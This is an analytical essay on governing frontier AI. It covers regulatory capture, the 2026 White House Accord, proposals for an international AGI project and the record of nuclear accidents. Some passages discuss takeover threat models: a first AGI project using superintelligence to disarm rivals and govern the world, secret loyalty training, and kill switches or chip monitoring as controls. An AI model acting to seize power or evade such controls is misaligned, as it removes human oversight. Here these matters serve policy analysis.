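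George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. This is called regulatory capture, when regulation serves the industry, or part of it, instead of the public. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers relied on them, and also where railways made mostly long hauls, for which trucks could not compete. Licensing frontier AI could similarly benefit the largest companies. If complying cost $200 million a year, a trillion-dollar company could easily pay, but most start-ups could not.

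In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, a former Pentagon economist, assumed that the head of a government bureau wants a bigger budget, which brings staff and prestige. The bureau is usually the only supplier of its service and knows its costs better than the legislators who fund it, so it can make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose an agency inspects AI models at $6 million each. The year's first inspection is worth $10 million to the public, and each further one is worth $100,000 less than the one before. After about 40 inspections, another would be worth less than it costs, and the public is about $80 million better off. But 80 inspections would cost $480 million and be worth about the same in total, so legislators who must choose between 80 and none have little reason to refuse. The agency grows to twice its proper size, which uses up the $80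 million gain. Niskanen later accepted that officials care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like, in which case the agency may become wasteful instead of large.

A national AGI project would fit his assumptions better than an inspection agency would. It would be the only supplier, its costs would be secret, and few legislators could judge whether it needed another $50 billion of chips. An inspection agency at least has to deal with companies that complain about needless inspections.

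### Thierer on politics inside the company

Thierer's June essay for the R Street Institute applies this tradition to AI. He expects government ownership to make companies compete for officials' favour instead of customers. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with those of the existing companies. This requires no bribery, because the commission needs those companies to keep the service running. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, and concluded that the only solution was to abolish it.

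The airline example doesn't fully support Thierer's argument. The board regulated prices and competition. After Congress abolished it, fares fell, and the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Still, a safety licence can keep out competitors, and a regulator that relied on three companies for the country's AI would face the pressure Kahn described.

His more recent examples come from the Trump administration, which has taken stakes in about a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel. It used a special share with veto rights to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A government with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers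 about politics. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer called even a 5% holding "a recipe for cronyism and regulatory capture". An ordinary 5% holding would not carry veto rights like those in U.S. Steel, though.

Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Public choice theory gives a good reason for this, since any one company has less to gain from lobbying over a law that treats all companies alike. But that doesn't show that general laws are enough for a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

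### Bostrom's company with two vetoes

Bostrom shares some of this distrust of the state, but his open global investment model, in which people worldwide could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, leaves the state a large role as regulator. In his illustration, the shares come in three classes that all earn profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone might buy Class A shares. The company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to its founders. A limit might stop any one country from holding more than, say, 20%.

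These classes would let a company raise money from everybody while keeping most of the votes away from states that reject the framework. They could also leave the public with little say in a company it mostly owns. If the founders held one share in every hundred as Class C and the public held the rest as Class A, the founders would have 1,000 votes to the public's 99, or 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread as widely as profits. But founders who already control a company have little reason to give that up.

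Investors would also need to believe that the host government would not seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom proposes several protections:

- The government's leaders would add to their promise not to nationalise the company a promise not to tax it punitively, repeat both from time to time, and ideally write them into laws and treaties.
- The company could keep some data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, so that the government could not seize everything at once.
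- Political and business elites in many countries would own shares, and would lose money if the government took the company.

Bostrom also expects old and widely respected property law to hold up better than a new institution that someone designed for AGI.

Bostrom hopes for a "dual veto" in which the company could refuse to build something the government wanted and the government could block a dangerous product, so a would-be dictator would need the cooperation of both. This protection fails when both sides gain, for instance if a president wanted a surveillance system and the company stood to earn billions from it. It is also weaker when there are several companies because, as Bostrom acknowledges, a rival may build what one company refuses to.

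Public choice theorists would see a deeper problem in this design, which protects the company from the state by creating the kind of small, rich and organised group that Olson expected to defeat the public. Bostrom counts lobbying among the company's protections and notes that defence contractors have reduced their risk of expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in key political districts. A senator who owned shares in the AGI company would have a personal reason to vote against nationalising it, as Bostrom intends, but also to vote against an expensive safety rule. In the single-company version, the government might subsidise the company, hamper its competitors and waive antitrust law, favours close to those on Stigler's list.

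American developers have moved towards selling shares to the public since Bostrom wrote. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman apparently expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder, which is a difficulty for a governance model that relies on those shareholders.

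### One Western project or several

People may oppose a national project because they distrust the state or because they distrust any single holder of advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson explore the second reason in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their best guess is that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They have little confidence in this view, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

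They expect a single project to concentrate power in several ways. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the skill to spot wrongdoing and a motive to expose it, so someone who secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them would be less likely to get caught. The project would also be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Because the president's attention is limited, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could. A well-designed project could include checks and balances, but its leaders could drop them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

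The other effects could be good or bad. A single project would end the race among Western companies, and by pooling their chips it might gain a long enough lead over China to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to defend against spies and more government help defending them, but it would attract more serious attacks. A very large one might also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies do now.

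Hadshar and Davidson's guess depends partly on their view that governments could regulate the bad effects of racing between several companies. Olson and Stigler give reasons to doubt that, so a reader who fears capture has less reason to accept the guess. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power also applies to private monopolies, so it counts against the single-company version of Bostrom's model almost as much as against a Manhattan Project. It gives no reason to prefer three companies to three government laboratories.

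### Has the AI industry captured its regulators?

Almost every rule helps some company, so it is easy to call any rule capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser should say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry reduces the benefit of regulation that is still worth having. Stigler's firms wanted more regulation to keep out rivals, but Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened.

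Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly worried that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 described influence over academics. These opinions predate President Trump's second term, so they are informed expectations, not evidence of what has happened since.

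Campaign donations provide more recent evidence. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the largest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee supporting Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The article also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. A worried majority facing a few very large donors looks a lot like Olson's example, but the donations don't prove that the donors got policies in return.

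Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI comes closer to testing whether states serve narrow interests. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, he had planned to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that the new order came less than two weeks after the postponed ceremony. The version Trump signed imposed no new mandatory regulations and gave the government a voluntary 30-day review window. The law firm Jones Walker found that the cuts were to the provision that was most demanding for the industry.

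The order clearly became weaker in a way that suited the developers, but we lack evidence that they caused the change. Sacks is a venture capitalist, but Thierer also quotes him warning against government control of AI, so he may have been acting on his beliefs. The companies also don't always get their way. The same administration spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's treatment of the company.

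### The White House Accord

The industry's role is easier to see in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pact during a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted the pact, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

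The text, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes "four layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises it at length. On December 3, the companies agreed dates for each layer with the administration's AI task force:

| Layer | What each company promised | Date | What the company can still decide |
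|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as in biology or hacking, and for unintended access to other systems | Plan by December 31, minimum standards by January 31 | How strict its standards are |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and get problems fixed | December 31 | Whom to appoint and how much power to give them |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire by December 31 | Which auditor to hire |
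| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31 | What to do about a bad report |

The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but they help much less in catching one that does the job badly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies commit to "minimum internal standards" but give no figures or tests.

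After the Enron scandal, Congress reformed financial auditing through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent board committees responsible for hiring a company's auditor. Because an auditor paid by its client has a reason to please that client, the act also created a public board to inspect auditors and penalise bad ones. The accord includes a similar committee but no public inspector. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

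The accord is a mixed case by Carpenter and Moss's standard. An industry leader reportedly wrote the terms of his own industry's oversight, which is good evidence of industry action. But the accord doesn't keep anyone out of the market or replace any existing law, so it leaves the public worse off only if it prevents a stronger law. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord will look like a useful first draft if Congress passes a binding version in 2027, but the charge of corrosive capture will be much stronger if legislators cite it as a reason to do nothing.

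### Anthropic's draft bill

Two weeks after the signing, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's procedure matters more than the casualty threshold Ackerman complained about. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That is hard to prove about a model nobody has released. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

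A company that drafts the law it will have to obey is doing what Stigler predicted, and replacing state laws with a single lenient federal one would benefit every developer. Yet the bill would also give the government the power to block models, which the accord does not. Companies also know things about their models that legislators need to hear. Somebody leaked the draft, and the advocates' reaction led Anthropic to say the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promise to rewrite it. Requiring companies to publish any legislative text they give to Congress would make such scrutiny routine without much hindering legitimate lobbying.

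### If officials are for sale, companies are the buyers

One weakness of the public choice argument for private stewardship is that private companies do most of the capturing of governments. The safety measure in the earlier example was worth $10 billion to society. It cost the firm $3 billion and saved it $1 billion in expected losses, so a law requiring it would cost the firm $2 billion on balance. If the benefits fell on 100 million households, each would gain $100. By Olson's reasoning the firm will lobby hard, the households will hardly notice, and the law may well fail. Licensed private development therefore depends on a government that can pass and enforce such laws despite pressure from the companies it licenses.

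Lobbying would continue under nationalisation even though there would be no shareholders. Chip makers, building contractors and the project's own managers would all want it to grow, as Niskanen would expect, and secrecy would help them. Someone who takes public choice theory seriously should therefore prefer the arrangement that is least rewarding to capture. That favours several developers over one, and simple general rules over negotiated exceptions. It also favours liability in the courts, because companies usually find juries harder to lobby than committees.

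Carpenter and Moss's book also includes a more direct remedy. In a chapter on insurance, Daniel Schwarcz studied public bodies that represent consumers before regulators, such as the Office of Public Insurance Counsel in Texas. Such an office gets around Olson's problem by collecting from everybody the small sum that few would volunteer. Ten cents a year from each of 100 million households would give an AI equivalent $10 million a year, enough to hire people who could read the auditors' reports and challenge them. It would need a legal right to see those reports, which the accord does not provide, and a budget fixed by formula, so that companies could not quietly lobby to cut it.

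## The case for an international body

A government that cares only about its own citizens will take risks with everyone else's lives. In the earlier two-player game, a body that counted every country's losses would hold back, because rushing would bring an expected loss of 500 for a gain of 40. A real international body would be less impartial, because its members would bargain for themselves, but it would have to listen to more of the people at risk than Washington does.

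People who want an international body often have quite different institutions in mind. An inspectorate mainly needs access, skill and the courage to report what it finds. A joint project that runs the models itself needs enormous funding, protection from spies, and someone to stop it from abusing the models.

### An inspectorate for AI

OpenAI made one of the best-known early calls for an inspectorate. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI efforts above some threshold of capability or computing power would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would deal with existential risk and leave countries to decide what an AI may say. Altman asked for much less when he addressed the UN Security Council in September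 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he wanted international standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how an inspectorate could grow out of existing institutions. National AI safety institutes would first test models together and agree on methods. An international agency would then check whether companies follow their published policies, try out remote monitoring and eventually send auditors into data centres. In one monitoring method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip being used for an undeclared training run fails to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Belfield would enforce this through a second treaty, under which only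 countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

Critics reply that AI is too easy to copy. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely for this reason, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield answers that training a model is a very physical process. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Many of the steps in making advanced chips can be done by only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

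This works for catching people who train frontier models, but less well for catching those who later train models with the same abilities. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer needs only 1/81 as much after four years. Belfield expects the inspection threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few companies, but a model that can help design a pathogen is still dangerous after better models exist. He concedes that his scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

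*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews another objection, that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. That was truer in 2025 than it is now. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

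The United States is the main obstacle to an international body. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" global regulation of AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council the next day that worries about control were no reason for a new global governance structure. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, still plans to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 next year. But inspectors could not enter the laboratories that matter most without American consent.

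Other countries could start building the tools to enforce a treaty before one exists. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff from several AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" AI development. Rivals have worked together on such tools before. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic monitoring in 1988 as a way to verify their 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests.

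### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a US government committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Its report concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material and rival nations would have strong reasons to cheat. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and to license nations to do harmless work. The plants would be spread across many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, other countries would know at once and have time to respond.

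President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. Under Baruch's version, the authority would own or manage all atomic activity that threatened world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages, once the controls were working.

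Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviets objected that Baruch's stages would let the United States keep its bombs while foreigners inspected Soviet territory. They also refused to give up the veto in a UN where the Americans could usually count on a majority, and saw foreign ownership of mines and plants as an attack on their sovereignty. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

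Historians still argue about whether better terms could have worked. Acheson thought the clause on the veto provoked the Soviets needlessly, since a serious violation would probably mean war whatever the council decided. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and under the plan he would have had to stop while the Americans kept what they had learned. An American-led AGI project would put China in much the same position, because Chinese companies would have to halt frontier training while American engineers carried on.

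### Why the first AGI project might become a world government

Baruch's authority would have owned plants and mines. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that whoever builds AGI first could end up governing everyone. The argument goes as follows:

1. If developers can make AGI do what they intend, the first project has to decide whom its AGI obeys. By default, that would be the project's own governing board.
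2. AGI might then improve AI research so quickly that it soon led to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
3. A project with superintelligence might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. The project would then decide what happened to the world, including whether to give any power back.

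Forethought thinks this is least likely to happen to a private company, because its government could see what was happening and seize the company. But a seizure would produce a hasty government project, so Forethought would rather have governments in charge from the start. It also points out that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, whereas democracies have at least been tested in that role.

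Forethought wants several governments to share control so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. It would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States would never agree to one vote per person worldwide. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

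Forethought makes a more debatable argument about the gains from including more people. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, but going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. It infers that most of the benefit comes from the first step. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of people represented is equally valuable, which the billions left out have little reason to accept.

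Forethought would fix each country's voting power in advance, since a country might otherwise seize control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. It would also weight the votes, because if each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. It wants the arrangement to expire so that people can design a permanent one later with AGI's help.

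### How Intelsat weighted its votes

The model for this design is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), co-written by Rose Hadshar, explains that a member's expected use of the satellites determined its votes, and its investment broadly followed its use. The 1964 interim agreement estimated use from long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico helped the United States get 60.1% of the votes. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%.

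This gave the Americans a veto but did not let them decide everything alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, they needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a deadlock over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

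Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies.

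A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Without the founders' condition, the United States could make major decisions alone in some cases. Companies could buy equity but not vote, so if they bought all of the 23% and only the other 77% counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same proposal, omits the founders' condition.

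Forethought adds technical checks. Each founder would hold part of the key to the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take six founders. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. But the project has to unlock the weights to run the model, and soldiers who controlled a data centre might be able to copy them or disable its kill switch. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse the switches, so it suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

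The founders would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated successfully, but in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The time limit offers the least protection after an intelligence explosion, the scenario that led Forethought to propose it, because the American lead might then grow every month and the United States would have little reason to accept a smaller share.

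### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom compares these designs with his own model of a company open to shareholders worldwide, which he put forward without "a very high level of conviction". He doubts that an international project could keep secrets. CERN can employ physicists from all over the world because it has few secrets to protect, but an AGI project would have to stop its staff, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection, from taking code or weights home. The small membership that Forethought proposes partly addresses this problem, since five of the nine founding countries already share intelligence through Five Eyes.

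He also expects an international project to be slow to set up and to run. Intelsat's history is fairly encouraging about the setup. Its members signed the interim agreement two years after Congress authorised the project, and launched a satellite eight months later. They moved this quickly partly because the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. Even so, AI companies would release several generations of models in two years. Forethought proposes that the project, once set up, keep pace by hiring one or more of the existing companies to do the development. The member governments would then oversee a company that understood the technology better than they did, which is the problem public ownership was supposed to solve.

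Intelsat also partly satisfies Bostrom's preference for old property law over new institutions, since it is a precedent for a joint project with weighted votes. But it never held anything that one member could have used to dominate the others.

Bostrom's most serious objection may be that rivals would carry on. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and a joint AGI project would not by itself stop others from building AGI. Members of the project Forethought proposes would therefore agree to stop frontier training outside it. Other countries that also stopped would receive equity, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Bostrom replies that if states were ready to accept such a ban, they might also accept one that favoured a company whose shares they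 could buy. He allows that China might prefer to defer to an intergovernmental project.

Forethought's answer to the worry about secrecy conflicts with its answer to the worry about rivals. Leaving a country out protects the project's secrets but gives that country a reason to build its own AGI. China could join, though not as a founder. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people, just above the 8% share at which a player in the earlier game holds back. If the game's prize were worth 120 instead of 100, the founders would rush.

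### Who would restrain the joint project?

A joint project that succeeded in banning frontier training elsewhere would be a monopoly. Its members could check one government that turned authoritarian if they acted before it controlled the AI, but they would have little reason to check each other when all of them gained at outsiders' expense. Hadshar and Davidson's warning about a single Western project also applies here, because a joint project would have no competitors to expose its wrongdoing. Forethought itself lists concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with regulated private companies. An inspectorate is much less dangerous in this respect, because a corrupt inspector might hide a violation but would have no model to misuse.

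Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project, or make it incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. It says the world-government argument shows only what becomes more desirable if one takes that scenario seriously, not what is best overall. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of this work belongs to a line of research Forethought does not plan to continue.

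In a footnote to the main proposal, its author reports having become "more hesitant" about an international project since writing it. The author now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. The first change weakens the argument more, because if progress does not accelerate sharply, competitors can catch up with the first AGI project, and it is much less likely to become a world government. Forethought still thinks somebody should work out the details in advance, in case some event suddenly makes governments willing to try.

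## How states have looked after nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Every proposal to put one or more governments in charge of AI assumes that states can look after something dangerous. They have had 81 years of practice with nuclear weapons and longer with chemical and biological ones. Governments kept many of their failures secret for decades, so their record looked better at the time than it does now.

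### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

The atomic bomb cost the United States about $2 billion. In 1944 the War Department briefed only seven congressional leaders on the secret project, and they got the funds through without debate. Bostrom notes that even they learned very little. Harry Truman, then a senator, chaired a committee investigating war spending that became curious about a vast plant in Washington State in 1943. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. When Truman became president in April 1945, he waited nearly two weeks for a full briefing.

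The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked much worse against the Soviet Union than against Congress. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, so Stalin knew far more about the project than most American senators did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers work by Toby Ord, who infers that an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still leak its main ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind. A government that ran a similar secret project to build AI might hide it from its own legislature more successfully than from its main competitor.

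### Thirty-two accidents

The Department of Defense's official list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, covers 32 accidents, mostly air crashes and fires, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In most of the early accidents a nuclear explosion was impossible, because crews carried the bomb's nuclear core separately or not at all. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which made it ready for immediate use but removed that protection.

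The total depends on what counts as an accident. The department left out a 1966 case in Florida, when a warhead came off a Navy missile, fell about eight feet and got a dent. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a 1970s study found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Some of the 32 entries also omit details or conflict with other records. For one 1968 accident in the Atlantic, the department wrote only that details remained classified. It placed the 1965 loss of a Navy aircraft, its pilot and its bomb more than 500 miles from land, but naval records that researchers published in 1989 put the aircraft's ship about 80 miles from one of Japan's Ryukyu Islands.

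On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the break-up pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, and the bomb then went through its firing sequence almost as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and when it hit the ground a switch in its nose sent the signal to fire. An arming switch, still set to "safe", stopped the signal. Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013) transcribes an internal film in which engineers at Sandia National Laboratories said that the same kind of switch had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents.

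The crash turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts. The department wrote that no explosion occurred, but a 1987 Sandia review quoted by Wellerstein found that the bomb's conventional explosives went off on impact.

After an armed bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the Air Force told the public that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately told officials that "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented one. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, found errors in a popular account of the accident but agreed that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. His memo stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it and the *Guardian* published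 it in 2013. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the Pentagon kept flying armed bombers around the clock for seven years after the Goldsboro crash and stopped only after two more crashes.

### Palomares and Thule

The first of those crashes was at Palomares in Spain, where a B-52 hit a refuelling tanker on January 17, 1966. Conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and another bomb sank in the sea. According to the Uranium Film Festival's *60 years ago in Palomares*, the American ambassador told the Spanish government about the bombs that day, but both governments kept quiet until the press exposed the story three days later.

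The ambassador was hardly better informed. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, has the recollections of Earl Wilson, the embassy's information chief. He and the ambassador found that the military's contingency plan had nothing to do with what was happening. The air base refused to share its cables, so for the first day or two they followed events through an Associated Press reporter who had found one of the village's two telephones. In early March, more than six weeks after the crash, officials first admitted that a bomb was missing, as The Press' *Admission by U.S* (1966) reported. The Defense Department recorded removing 1,400 tons of "slightly contaminated" soil and vegetation. In 2015, after Spanish authorities found more contamination, the United States agreed to finish the cleanup, according to Physics Today's *US agrees to clean area in Spain contaminated by hydrogen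 bombs* (2015).

Two years after Palomares, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The Pentagon announced the next day that the plane had carried nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash. Denmark, which governed Greenland, banned nuclear weapons there, and its prime minister declared that no armed American aircraft could fly over the island. *Denmark's Thulegate* (Kristensen, 2004) reports that they had in fact been doing so almost daily since 1961. The United States had also stored nuclear weapons on the ground at Thule between 1958 and 1965. In 1995 Denmark's foreign minister told the press that this had never happened, and a few days later he received a letter from the United States saying that it had.

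An earlier Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had helped bring this about. In 1957 the American ambassador asked whether Denmark wanted to know if the United States put nuclear weapons in Greenland, and Hansen avoided restating his country's policy. State Department officials came to believe that they could do "almost anything, literally, that we want to in Greenland", according to the National Security Archive. The same could happen in a joint AI project, where the junior partner's leaders may prefer not to know what the senior partner is doing.

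### False alarms and a mistaken flight

A state can also use a weapon deliberately because it mistakenly believes it is under attack. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile launch because an exercise scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert. Newspapers reported the incident within days. A faulty chip caused another false alarm the following June.

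In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the sensors. The public learned about it only in the 1990s. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces a Chatham House list that includes this alarm among 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002.

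In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realising that they carried live nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the usual guards and then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Officers leaked the story to *Military Times* within a week. The following year, after the Pentagon discovered that the Air Force had also sent missile fuses to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the service's civilian and military chiefs. Outsiders found out quickly and senior people lost their jobs, as should happen after such a failure, but it took a leak to make the error public.

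### Luck or good organisation?

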